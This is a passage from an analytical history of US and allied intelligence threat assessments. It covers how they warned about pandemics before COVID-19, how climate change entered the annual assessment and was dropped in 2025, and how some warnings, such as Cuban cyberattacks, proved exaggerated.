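Noah and Fidas described three possible courses for the next twenty years. In the one they thought most likely, the threat would worsen for about a decade, mainly because of AIDS, and then ease as treatment and prevention improved. They made an exception for "the appearance of a deadly and highly infectious new disease". They also cited the US Institute of Medicine's view that the next major threat to the country might be a previously unknown microbe. The estimate therefore allowed for a disease like COVID-19, but only as something that would upset the main forecast. Because the drafters could not say when such a disease would appear, they based that forecast on diseases whose cases they could count.

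They also judged that an effective global system for detecting outbreaks and responding to them was probably at least a decade away.

The estimate soon helped persuade the White House to name AIDS a threat to national security, according to The Independent's *African Aids epidemic 'could cause revolution and war'*. A year later David Gordon, who had overseen the estimate, told American ambassadors in Nairobi that AIDS might be the most serious health threat in recorded history (International Information Programs, *AIDS May Be Most Serious Health Threat in Recorded History*, 2001). In 2003 President Bush announced a $15 billion program against the disease. Few, if any, intelligence estimates on health have helped to achieve more, and this one concerned an epidemic that was already killing more than two million people a year.

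### SARS, bird flu and a paragraph on page 21

SARS, a new respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, broke out in southern China in late 2002, and Chinese officials hid its extent for months. The rest of the world first learned of the outbreak from notices on ProMED, an email network that the Federation of American Scientists had created in 1993. SARS killed fewer than 800 people before health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. In August 2003 the National Intelligence Council issued an assessment titled *SARS: Down But Still a Threat*.

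Bird flu then became the main worry. A strain called H5N1 was spreading through Asian poultry and killing more than half of the people known to have caught it. In November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Three months later John Negroponte, the first Director of National Intelligence, told senators that his agencies had widened their idea of biological threats beyond weapons to include natural pandemics. *Global Trends 2025*, a long-range forecast that the National Intelligence Council published in 2008, said a pandemic would probably begin where people live close to animals, as in much of China and Southeast Asia. It listed bird flu as the most likely cause but also named the SARS coronavirus.

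The 2009 flu pandemic, which emerged in Mexico, was milder than planners had feared, but the intelligence chiefs kept warning about pandemics. In 2013, Clapper described a threat much like COVID-19. He wrote that a new respiratory disease able to kill or incapacitate more than 1 percent of its victims would be "among the most disruptive events possible", according to a commentary in The Edge Singapore.

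Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, signed the last three assessments before the pandemic. In the first, Coats (2017) called a severe health emergency "possible in any given year" and wrote that a new microbe could "spread rapidly and kill millions". He named bird flu and Middle East respiratory syndrome, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The next year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2018) named the same two dangers and cited a World Bank estimate that a severe flu pandemic could cause more than 100 million deaths. In the best-known warning, issued on 29 January 2019, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) expected the United States to remain vulnerable to an outbreak that could cause "massive rates of death and disability". It added that recent improvements in global health security might not be enough, because outbreaks were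 becoming more frequent.

These passages look prophetic now, but a busy reader could easily have missed them on pages 14, 17 and 21. In 2017 the warning was the last paragraph of a health passage that began with Zika and went on to drug-resistant gonorrhea. The 2018 and 2019 editions both predict that a major outbreak would "increase calls on the United States for support", which suggests that the analysts saw the country largely as a source of aid for places hit by disease. None of the three passages mentions American hospitals, laboratories or stocks of masks. The intelligence agencies watch foreign dangers, so tracking domestic supplies was not their job, and a member of Congress would not have learned from these passages how few masks the country had.

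### What officials did with the warnings

For two decades, planners had been pointing out many of the problems that arose in 2020, according to Think Global Health. In January 2017, outgoing Obama officials took the incoming Trump team through an exercise about a global flu pandemic. In 2019, the Trump administration's own health security strategy again identified gaps in preparedness, Think Global Health reported. The think tank CSIS published another warning that November. Stephen Morrison, who directs its global health work, said White House officials had met the recommendations with silence and even resistance, according to PBS's *I Feel Anguished* (2020).

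Some of the Trump administration's actions made things worse. In May 2018, Trump's aides dismissed the global health security staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, TIME reported in March 2020. The White House later argued that it had merged their work into another office. PREDICT, a program that searched the world for animal viruses that might infect people, lost its funding in September 2019. But the neglect began before Trump took office. The government had handed out most of its emergency stock of high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced them.

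Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failures, thinks the general warnings were predictably ineffective. In Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19*, he points out that Coats warned in the same testimony about cyber attacks, nuclear weapons, rival powers and environmental change, so even a willing official would not have known which threat to address first. Dahl calls this strategic warning and argues that leaders seldom act on it, responding instead to tactical warning about a particular threat as it arises.

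He is right about how officials behave, but the excuse is weaker for disease than for terrorism. Officials cannot work out which airport to guard from a general warning about hijackers, but a general warning about respiratory disease is enough to justify buying masks and building up laboratories, since both are useful against nearly any respiratory virus. Most of the useful preparation for a pandemic has to happen before there is anything specific to report.

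### The assessment that stayed secret

The two officials who described the unreleased 2020 assessment to TIME said it again warned, in terms similar to those of 2019, that the United States was unprepared for a global pandemic. The draft evidently contained no great revelation about the new virus. Its publication would still have mattered because Joseph Maguire would have had to discuss pandemics on camera at the House hearing set for 12 February, while his agencies' secret reports on the virus were growing more alarming and the president was telling the public not to worry.

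His office later refused a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *COVID-19 Highlights Need for Public Intelligence* (2020). The federation complained that, during the crisis, the agencies offered the public little beyond reminders to wash their hands.

### Thirty days in January

On 30 December 2019 someone posted a notice on ProMED about chatter on Chinese social media concerning an unexplained illness in Wuhan. The next day an analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence put the notice into a tracking tool and considered whether it called for a warning. That is the earliest activity that investigators for the House Intelligence Committee (2022) could find in any American intelligence agency when they reviewed the agencies' performance. (Some news reports had claimed that American intelligence detected the outbreak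 in November. The center denied it.)

Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, laid out the sequence in his introduction to the report:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 January | An intelligence officer briefs President Trump on the virus for the first time and says it does not appear that deadly |
| 24 January | The medical intelligence center gives the virus a "roughly even chance" of causing a pandemic within four months |
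| 29 January | The agencies receive their first community-wide order to collect more information |
| 30 January | The CIA starts producing short regular updates on the virus |
| Early February | Analysts from one agency help write an item for the President's Daily Brief that judges containment unlikely |
| 13 March | Trump declares a national emergency |

The 23 January entry comes from a statement by the director's office, which Dahl cites in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020). The rest comes from the House Intelligence Committee.

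The collection order came 29 days after the tracking tool. Until then, the agencies' analysts worked almost entirely from public sources and diplomatic reports, so they knew little more than a diligent newspaper reader. Secret sources could have helped most during this period, because Chinese officials were concealing how the disease was spreading. According to CNN (2022), the first valuable report from a clandestine source reached analysts only in late January. Analysts at the medical center told the committee how frustrated they had become. One briefer who faced angry questions from officials had to explain that the agencies were "not structured" to provide what the officials wanted.

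The analysts who understood disease best worked in a small center inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, where the White House and Congress seldom heard from them. Schiff's committee found that the agencies had funded the subject inconsistently, and it criticized a culture that treated disease as a "soft" threat. Few analysts wrote about disease, so few people asked collectors for secrets about it, and without secrets the analysts had little to offer that a public health agency could not. The committee wanted a new health security center partly to break this cycle.

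### Did the agencies fail, or did the president?

In *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023), Dahl argues that intelligence agencies failed. He compares the pandemic with Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001. In each case, there were plenty of general warnings but too little specific information until it was too late, and leaders were reluctant to listen. He also faults the public health system. A Senate committee later found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks, missed at least half the cases entering the United States in January and February 2020. Canada's network for detecting outbreaks early did not give a useful warning either.

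On 7 February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than a severe flu, while he was saying milder things in public. Dahl doesn't excuse Trump, but thinks a different president would not have done better without earlier and more specific warning, according to Ikani's (2024) review of Dahl's book, *The COVID-19 intelligence failure*. Dahl also believes that when leaders ignore a warning, intelligence officers "must be ready to push harder". Ikani notes that scholars of intelligence disagree about this, and some fear that officers who push will end up recommending policy.

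The opposing view is that the intelligence agencies did their job but the government failed to act on their warnings. The agencies had warned of a pandemic for years, and almost seven weeks before the national emergency was declared, they told the White House that one was a serious possibility. Schiff comes close to this view. He criticizes the agencies' slow start but writes that by the end of January their warnings were serious, were growing more so every day, and "still failed to move President Trump". NBC Washington read the report as partly vindicating the agencies.

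The House Intelligence Committee's Democratic majority produced the report, and the minority published its own on where the virus came from. Schiff led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial during those same weeks, which is a reason to treat his verdict on the president with some caution. The dates in the report are harder to dismiss, and several reflect badly on the agencies. The administration refused to give the committee the relevant items from the President's Daily Brief, so the account of what Trump received in writing relies partly on inference.

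The early responses of Taiwan and South Korea suggest that a focusing event, in this case an earlier outbreak, can prompt preparations that repeated American warnings did not. On 31 December 2019, the day the American analyst logged the ProMED notice, Taiwanese health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check the passengers. They were acting on an online post about Chinese doctors' messages, which was no better than the information the analyst had. But SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government had rebuilt its disease control system in response. South Korea, which moved quickly to mass testing, had been through a deadly outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome in 2015.

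Dahl is therefore probably wrong that governments needed better intelligence before they could act. He would reply that Trump was not the only leader to waste February, and that seems right too. Governments in Italy, Britain and many American states also wasted it, and most of them were not at odds with their own intelligence agencies. In the United States, the agencies wasted much of January, when little of the virus had reached the country, and the White House wasted most of February, when the medical center had already put the chance of a pandemic at about even. Trump did restrict travel from China at the end of January, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty and the government had no good substitute for weeks. The failure to prepare and respond seems to have done more harm than the intelligence failure. Still, the first thing an intelligence officer told the president about the virus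 was that it did not seem very deadly, which probably weakened the response.

### Britain prepares for influenza

Britain's warnings about a pandemic were prominent. The government gave pandemic influenza its top impact rating in its first public risk register, in 2008, and in every later edition up to COVID-19. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States.

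The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza was a reasonable concern, since every respiratory pandemic from 1918 to 2009 had been influenza, but she criticized officials for treating one detailed scenario as if it represented the whole danger.

British officials scored each risk on a single reasonable worst case. In the 2017 register, the worst case for pandemic influenza had half the population falling ill and as many as 750,000 people dying. A separate entry covered new infectious diseases such as SARS. Because SARS had killed nobody in Britain, officials imagined a worst case of several thousand people ill and up to 100 dead, with doctors containing the virus in hospitals. They had no entry for an unfamiliar virus that spread everywhere, as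 COVID-19 did.

Planners then prepared for the entry with 750,000 deaths. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus and that trying would waste resources. This assumption is defensible for influenza, because people pass it on within two or three days, which leaves little time to find their contacts, and because drugs and a vaccine industry already exist. So the planners took mass infection as given and prepared for its consequences, stockpiling antiviral drugs and considering how to store bodies. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic arrived, told the inquiry that this whole approach had been wrong.

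The antiviral drugs were useless against a coronavirus, and the main thing a government could do was slow the spread until scientists had a vaccine. Planners had neglected the tools for doing this. In mid-February 2020 Public Health England, which was responsible for tracing contacts, could handle about five new cases a week and hoped to raise that to fifty. On 12 March the government gave up tracing contacts in the community. It had no worked-out plan for mass testing or border quarantine, and had hardly considered the national lockdown it imposed on 23 March.

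Some British officials had seen part of the problem. In February 2016 they ran Alice, an exercise on Middle East respiratory syndrome in which participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective clothing, but it led to little action. That October about 950 people took part in Cygnus, a much larger exercise on influenza. Its organizers found that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic even of the disease it was planning for. Many of their recommendations had not been carried out when COVID-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

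Cygnus showed that the country was not fully ready even for influenza, so the scenario can't be blamed for everything. Full readiness for influenza would have meant more protective equipment and more spare capacity in care homes, and both would have saved lives in 2020. Some of the flu work also helped. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and Parliament passed a version of it within days as the Coronavirus Act. But the scenario does explain why the country lacked certain things altogether. The American warnings were too general to guide purchases, whereas the British worst case was specific enough to do so and steered them toward flu drugs.

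Hallett recommended that officials stop relying on single worst cases and assess a range of scenarios for each risk. For example, they could vary how a disease spreads and how long people carry it before they feel ill, then look for measures that work in most of the scenarios. By then the Cabinet Office had replaced the influenza entry with a general one for any pandemic. The new entry still described a single worst case, with up to 840,000 deaths.

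### The health section comes and goes

After COVID-19, disease moved up the American assessment at once. It stayed there for about as long as the pandemic was in the news.

| Edition | Where disease appears |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | A health passage inside a chapter on "human security" |
| 2020 | Unreleased |
| 2021 | First among the transnational issues |
| 2022 and 2023 | Its own chapter, "Health Security" |
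| 2024 | A shorter section, grouped with the environment and migration |
| 2025 | No health section |
| 2026 | No health section |

In its 2022 intelligence act, Congress added foreign biological threats to the mission of the National Counterproliferation Center, a small office under the Director of National Intelligence. The center then added "Biosecurity" to its name. Schiff's committee described this as an interim step toward a center for global health. Avril Haines, the director under President Biden, gave the subject a higher priority. Schiff wrote in 2022 that changes were coming "slowly, but surely", but he warned that the country might repeat what CSIS had called a cycle of "crisis and complacency", in which each outbreak brings promises of money and reform that are not kept.

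The March 2025 edition, the first under a new director, Tulsi Gabbard, omitted the health section. Two months earlier, a patient in Louisiana had died of H5N1 bird flu, the first such death in the United States. The same strain had alarmed Bush's officials twenty years before and was now infecting American dairy herds. In August Gabbard announced large staff cuts and a plan to fold the biosecurity center's work into other parts of her office.

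Nobody has published a judgment that pandemics have become less likely, and the director does not have to explain an omission. There is a hint of the reasoning in the foreword to the 2026 edition, where ODNI advises readers to be "cautious about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". That edition's contents page has headings for the Arctic, quantum computing and space, but the closest heading to disease is "WMD", for weapons of mass destruction.

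## How did climate change get into the US assessment, and why was it dropped in 2025?

The annual assessment dropped both climate change and its health section in March 2025. Climate change had appeared in all fifteen editions that US directors of national intelligence published between 2009 and 2024, under Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It had always fit awkwardly, because the assessment deals mostly with governments and armed groups that wish the United States harm. Analysts got around this by describing climate change as something that makes other threats worse. That description helped keep it in the assessment for years but also made it easy to remove.

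### Two CIA papers about a colder world

The CIA was studying climate by August 1974, but its analysts were looking at the effects of cooling, and the planet has since warmed. In 1972 India's monsoon had been poor, northern China and the Soviet Union had suffered droughts, and the world had used up most of its spare grain. Some climatologists also thought the planet was cooling. *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate* (1974), by the CIA's Office of Political Research, describes what would follow if they were right.

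According to the paper, a cooler climate would shorten the growing season in the Soviet Union and northern China and hurt the parts of Asia and Africa that depend on the monsoon, while American farms would hardly suffer. The United States already supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports, so it might regain the dominance it had just after the Second World War. But powerful countries that ran short of food might try to get grain by any means, and there could be huge migrations, "sometimes backed by force". The paper carried a note that it was not an official CIA position.

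A second CIA study from the same month cited a University of Wisconsin forecast that the climate of 1600 to 1850 was returning, with its droughts and famines. The study also asked whether the agency could depend on climatology to project the future, according to *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*, a page on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

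The agency had relied on the wrong climatologists, since most of those who published forecasts in the 1970s expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet. The recognition lag is therefore more fairly measured from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had begun, than from 1974. The political forecasts in the 1974 paper have held up better. The agency expected hunger, migration and unrest in poor countries, with the United States better off than most, and in 2008 the intelligence community predicted much the same as a result of warming.

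### Seventy scientists with security clearances

American spy satellites had been photographing the earth since 1960, and civilian scientists wanted the pictures. In 1978 President Carter asked the CIA to look into releasing them, but the agency decided the time was not right. Senator Al Gore made the same request in 1990. The Cold War was ending, the CIA was looking for new work, and in January 1992 its director, Robert Gates, cautiously agreed. Baker and Zall took part in the events they describe in *The MEDEA Program*. Linda Zall was the CIA officer Gates told to review the archive.

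About 70 environmental scientists received high-level clearances to judge what the classified systems could show. The group, which became known as MEDEA, soon found that the satellites had not photographed what it needed. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed pictures of the sea rather than of intelligence targets. The agencies then took about 1,800 images of "non-traditional targets" such as glaciers, forests and sea ice. In February 1995 President Clinton released more than 800,000 old images. Scientists could compare an image from 1962 with one from 1994 to see how far the Aral Sea had shrunk.

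According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Cold-War Partners*, some intelligence officials feared that the scientists would interfere with spying, and some scientists doubted that the data would be very useful. The program ended in 2001, but nobody canceled the instructions to the satellites, which kept photographing Arctic sea ice for eight years. By the time MEDEA met again in 2008, thousands of pictures had accumulated.

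MEDEA contributed little to threat assessment, though it did a lot for science, because its members studied the earth and did not judge dangers to the United States. Deutch included a heading on the environment in his 1996 brief, but the assessment did not regularly include passages on climate change until 2009.

### Eleven retired officers and a letter

In April 2007 CNA, a research organization that works largely for the US Navy, published a report on climate change and security with the advice of eleven retired generals and admirals. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", and officials soon adopted the phrase. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who chaired a House intelligence subcommittee, wrote to McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, to ask for a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject. He replied that an estimate would be "entirely appropriate". But when Democrats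 put the request into an intelligence bill, opponents ridiculed them on the House floor, as Eshoo recalled in *Opening Statement of Chairwoman Anna G. Eshoo* (2008).

In *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (2008), Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, traced the work further back, to a 2006 review of intelligence priorities. He told Congress that the draft bill of spring 2007 then led his staff to raise it to a National Intelligence Assessment, a looser product than the estimate Eshoo wanted. Both accounts can be true, since the analysts already had the idea and the officers and the House gave it priority. The officers probably helped most by making the subject respectable. Climate had been Gore's cause, and skeptics could mock him more easily than eleven retired commanders, though some evidently mocked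 the commanders too.

The list of issues that opened McConnell's annual assessment in February 2008 included food prices but still left out climate change. But at a threats hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a senator called climate change a long-term threat and said the committee eagerly awaited the council's findings.

The intelligence agencies do no climate research, so Fingar's staff relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews the science, and mostly used a projection from the middle of the panel's range. They added data on water shortages, rising seas and vulnerable populations, then worked with outside experts to judge how well each country could cope. To decide which effects mattered to national security, they asked whether an effect would hurt the United States, an ally or a trading partner, or cause a disaster that used up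 American resources. They also asked whether it would significantly change a country's political, military, economic or social strength.

The analysts looked ahead to 2030. Scientists had told them that the changes projected for that year would occur even if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide immediately, so they could treat the physical changes as fixed and concentrate on the politics.

The analysts judged that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state collapse by 2030, but that it would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government, above all in sub-Saharan Africa. They expected it to harm the United States mainly through its effects on other countries, and thought North American grain yields might rise by 5 to 20 percent. They also thought that policies to deal with climate change might affect American interests more than climate change itself.

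They avoided the mistake of 1974 by taking the science as given, but this also led them to repeat the panel's errors. Fingar told Congress that yields of some rain-fed African crops could fall by as much as half by 2020. The panel had taken that figure from a short policy paper about three North African countries, and Africa's total grain harvest in fact grew.

Fingar presented the findings in June 2008 at a joint hearing, where the two parties quarreled over them (Weisshaar, 2008, *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment*). The assessment stayed classified at the lowest level, Confidential. Eshoo thought it should not be secret, since the analysts had relied on public sources. The National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that gets government records released, was still asking for it in February 2025. Its *Archive Calls on DNI to Declassify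 2008 Report on Security Implications* (2025) includes the remark "There's no secret stuff in here".

### How a danger with no enemy got in

Deutch had told senators in 1996 that a threat needs intent as well as capability. A drought has no intent, but the people who take advantage of one may. Scott Moore, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Time (2025) the example of a country where extremist ideas are already spreading. A severe drought makes people give up farming and move to cities, where they struggle to find work and lose their old social ties. Some of them then become easier for extremists to recruit. Calling drought a "threat multiplier" means only that it increases a threat intelligence agencies already cover, in this case terrorism.

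The argument suited the agencies because their analysts already followed the stability of countries such as Pakistan and Haiti, and could add climate to the things they watched without learning atmospheric physics. The argument also kept the agencies out of a domestic political fight. Fingar said that his team had not analyzed the causes of climate change, and an agency that studies foreign threats could hardly have done so without discussing American power stations and cars.

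The National Security Archive (2025) complained that the idea had "straightjacketed" more than twenty years of environmental intelligence and that the agencies had historically overlooked the human role in warming. The emphasis on trouble abroad also drew attention away from direct damage at home, although Eshoo had warned in 2008 that flooding threatened as many as 48 coastal military installations.

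It is also hard to tell how much climate change worsens other threats. Syria is the usual example, because a severe drought came before its civil war, but researchers still disagree about whether the drought contributed much to the war. And if climate change only aggravates other threats, a director can cut it from the assessment, keep the other threats, and argue that nothing important is missing.

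### Fifteen editions

Climate change became a regular part of the assessment in February 2009, when Blair discussed it near the end of his text. *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate* (Sikorsky, 2025) quotes the passages in which he wrote that climate change was not traditionally viewed as a threat, then repeated the main judgments of 2008 almost word for word. Erin Sikorsky is well informed, having led climate analysis at the National Intelligence Council, but she is not neutral, because she directs a research group that wants governments to take the subject more seriously.

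Most of this table is based on page numbers listed by her group, the Center for Climate and Security, in its *Climate and Security Resources*. Some of the pages also deal with related subjects such as water and food.

| Edition | Where climate change appears |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Absent from the opening list of issues |
| 2009 and 2010 | Three or four pages near the end |
| 2011 and 2012 | One page near the end |
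| 2013 to 2016 | Three to six pages, starting on page 9 or 10 |
| 2017 to 2019 | Two or three pages, starting on page 12, 16 or 21 |
| 2020 | Unreleased |
| 2021 to 2024 | Several places, including the first few pages |
| 2025 | No section; a mention of melting sea ice |
| 2026 | No section; one sentence on extreme weather and migration |

The intelligence agencies kept writing about climate change in the assessment through Trump's first term, although he had called global warming a hoax. In 2018 they expected a warming climate, pollution, the loss of species and water shortages to fuel discontent "and possibly upheaval" that year. In January 2019 they wrote that droughts, fires, floods and rising seas were intensifying and threatened food, water, health and infrastructure.

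### Two closures and a blocked statement

The offices that worked on climate did not last as long as the assessment's passages about it. In 2009 the CIA opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security to judge how climate change would affect security and help decide which secret images scientists could have, according to Gizmodo. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican from Wyoming, tried to block its funding almost at once. The center's secrecy then made it hard to defend. When Jeffrey Richelson, a scholar at the National Security Archive, asked for its studies, the CIA refused to release any. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) doubted that a center that treated every document as a danger to national security could say anything useful about climate, and suggested giving the money to someone who could. The CIA closed the center in 2012 after House Republicans complained that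 climate was not the agency's business, according to The Verge Today's *The cia is funding a study on geoengineering*.

MEDEA ended for a second time in 2015. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the CIA confirmed this days after Obama had called climate change "an immediate risk to our national security", and that a spokesman said the projects were complete. Both closures came under a president who took the danger seriously.

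In Trump's first term, the White House kept an intelligence analyst's written statement on climate change out of the congressional record. Rod Schoonover, a scientist and analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, was one of three witnesses at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on climate change in June 2019. The other two, from the National Intelligence Council and naval intelligence, submitted written statements, but the White House only let Schoonover speak. Officials had wanted him to cut his summary of climate science because it did not fit the administration's position, and one comment on the draft dismissed "tipping points" as a propaganda slogan. Both the statement and the version with the White House's comments later became public. Schoonover resigned that summer.

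Nobody had stopped Coats from covering much of the same ground in his January assessment, but he had described the effects of climate change without setting out the science. Schoonover included the science, and the White House rejected that part. The White House also tried and failed that year to give William Happer, a physicist who disputed mainstream climate science, a position from which he could censor climate analysis, according to Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*.

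A week after taking office in January 2021, Biden ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. While working on the estimate, the council published *Global Trends 2040*, which predicted that climate change would "force states to make hard choices and tradeoffs" (quoted in Intel Today, *Earth Day 2021*, 2021). The estimate followed in October, more than fourteen years after Eshoo had asked for one.

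The 2021 estimate developed the 2008 idea that policies might matter more than weather. It predicted that governments would argue over who should cut emissions and who should pay, and warned that a country might try to cool the planet on its own. It listed eleven countries that seemed especially vulnerable, including Afghanistan, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Climate change got a regular passage in the annual assessment 21 years after Hansen's 1988 testimony, and its own estimate after 33 years.

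### "Has global climate change been solved?"

On 25 March 2025, Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, asked Gabbard who had decided to leave climate change out of the assessment. He told her it had been in all eleven earlier reports he had seen, according to the exchange printed by the Tampa Free Press. His count of eleven reports was right, since he had joined the Senate in 2013 and there was no 2020 edition.

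Gabbard replied that she could not speak for earlier decisions and that this assessment dealt with the "most extreme and critical direct threats". She said the agencies were aware of what was happening in the environment and how it might affect operations, and that she "didn't recall" telling anyone to avoid the subject. King warned that the agencies might now overlook the effects of climate change on migration, famine and political violence (Davidson, *Senator questions climate’s omission from threats list*, 2025). The senators spent most of the hearing on a group chat about military plans to which officials had accidentally added a journalist (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025).

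Gabbard's reason is coherent, though limited. The assessment looks mainly one year ahead, and the agencies had been writing since 2008 that most of the harm to the United States from climate change would be indirect, which she could have cited in her defense. The layout of the 2025 edition also made the cut nearly automatic, because ODNI arranged threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug cartels and ending with hostile states.

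But ODNI did not apply the test of directness very strictly. The same edition has passages on China's falling birth rate and Russia's shortage of skilled soldiers, which threaten Americans even less directly than a failed harvest in Guatemala. Analysts could apparently mention an effect of warming as long as they did not discuss warming itself. The section on China says that "melting sea ice" is opening the Arctic to shipping, but Sikorsky pointed out that a separate box on Russia and the Arctic leaves out the ice.

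Supporters of the removal thought listing climate change had been political in the first place. Townhall (2025), a conservative website, recalled that Biden had called climate change the biggest threat facing America, and welcomed an end to "hysteria and grifting". RedState's *Gabbard Removes 'Climate Change' From Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) described King's surprise at the omission as "very bored-looking".

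The removal of climate change looks more political than its listing did. It came in the first edition after Trump's return, while his appointees were cutting climate work across the government. Nobody has produced an order to remove it, but officials who knew Trump's views may not have needed one. The analysis behind the listing dates from George W. Bush's administration, and Coats, a former Republican senator, kept the subject in three editions under Trump. If the listing had been a partisan habit, it would not have lasted under presidents of both parties. Supporters of the removal do have a point about Biden, whose language went well beyond that of his own analysts and who made the 2021 estimate a priority for political reasons, as presidents do. But the annual assessment never ranked climate change first under him or any other president.

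Gabbard (2026) opened the following year's testimony by citing Trump's National Security Strategy, which rejects climate change as a harmful ideology, and said that the new assessment followed a "structure of priorities". This time, ODNI included one sentence on the subject, in the section about migration. It expected extreme weather to "indirectly drive migration" from poor countries, particularly in Central America. This is a brief version of the threat-multiplier argument, but it doesn't mention climate change. The Arctic had its own section, which described the region as increasingly "accessible" but, as Sikorsky noted, didn't explain why.

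### The office that looked twenty years ahead

In August 2025, as part of wider staff cuts, Gabbard dismantled the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that covered climate and the environment. The group also wrote *Global Trends*, which the council had published every four years since 1997. A new edition was due, but Gabbard's office complained that the draft broke professional standards. According to Sikorsky, Gabbard also accused the group of pursuing political aims that conflicted with Trump's national security goals.

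The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check the complaint about standards. If the work was poor, Gabbard was right to stop it. But a forecast is not flawed just because it conflicts with a president's priorities. Analysts looking twenty years ahead have to write about dangers the current president has not prioritized, because someone else will be in office by then.

The loss of *Global Trends* affects more than climate analysis. National Intelligence Estimates on slow-developing dangers usually appear when a president or Congress asks for them, whereas *Global Trends* came out on a schedule and required analysts to consider such dangers whether or not anyone was interested. Sikorsky and two colleagues argued that the government was destroying its capacity to analyze future trends, including those in artificial intelligence, global public health and climate change.

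A defender of the cut could answer that universities and think tanks also write long-range forecasts and that officials seldom act on any of them. The pandemic gives that argument some support, since the 2008 edition of *Global Trends* had named a coronavirus as a possible cause of a pandemic and the country still ran short of masks. Congress can also order estimates by law, as it did on pandemics in 2020, but its members have to know about a danger first, and *Global Trends* was one of the places where they could learn about it.

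### Abroad: Germany, Britain and Australia

Some allies that had relied on American analysis now have their own. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked with climate researchers on an intelligence assessment of climate risk. Sikorsky dates its publication to 2024, but the government presented it in February 2025, weeks before Gabbard's first hearing.

Britain published a security assessment of nature loss in January 2026. Officials warned that ecosystems important to the world's food supply, such as the Amazon rainforest and the coral reefs of Southeast Asia, could collapse, and that Britain could not feed itself if imports failed. The government had withheld the assessment for months. It released a shortened version after campaigners filed a freedom of information request, according to British press reports.

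Australia's Office of National Intelligence finished a climate assessment in 2022, but the government had not released it by March 2026, despite demands from senators and retired military officers. The government has published a separate study of climate risks inside Australia, which civilian agencies prepared.

One legitimate reason to keep such a document secret is that it may identify which neighbors are most likely to fall into disorder, and Australia needs good relations with the Pacific island states. The subject itself is unlikely to shock those states, since they and Australia declared in 2018 that climate change was "the single greatest threat" to the peoples of the Pacific.

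## Which listed dangers were exaggerated or never arrived?

Computer attacks, pandemics and climate change were all real dangers, so a history based only on them makes every delay in recognizing a danger look like a mistake. Intelligence chiefs have also warned Congress about dangers that mostly didn't materialize. Those warnings are harder to study because Congress rarely orders inquiries into predicted disasters that didn't happen.

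### Fidel Castro's hackers

On 7 February 2001, Senator Ron Wyden asked Vice Admiral Thomas Wilson, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whether Cuba was a military threat. Wilson replied that Cuba's conventional forces were not strong, but that it could use "asymmetric tactics", meaning ways for a weak country to get around a strong one's advantages. Asked for an example, he suggested "information warfare or computer network attack" to disrupt the movement of American forces to the region. When Wyden asked whether this was a real threat, Wilson said there was "certainly the potential" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2001, hearing transcript).

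Two days later McCullagh (2001) reported for Wired News that Castro "may be preparing a cyberattack", which went well beyond what Wilson had said. Wilson had offered no public evidence even for his milder claim. In the long written statement he submitted that day, *The Emerging Global Security Environment* (Wilson, 2001), he did not name Cuba. He described the threat from information operations as "limited today" and wrote that almost any interested adversary could get basic attack tools from the internet, but that few had the skill to use them well.

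Before Wilson testified, a Navy threat assessment reported in September 2000 had named Cuba alongside Russia, China and India, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). But Dan Verton, a Computerworld writer and former intelligence officer, thought Wilson's testimony was worthless. "A monkey could tell me that he has the capability," Verton (2001) wrote in reply to *Feds Say Fidel Is Hacker Threat*, a mailing-list copy of the Wired story. He accused Wilson of promoting fear to protect a budget.

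Castro dismissed the claim as "craziness". A year later, the Bush administration was reviewing its Cuba policy, including whether Cuba could disrupt military communications over the internet, according to the Associated Press' *Official* (2002). Richard Clarke, the White House technology adviser, had just given senators a list of countries with people trained in internet warfare, and he did not name Cuba. No Cuban attack of the kind Wilson described became known in the following years.

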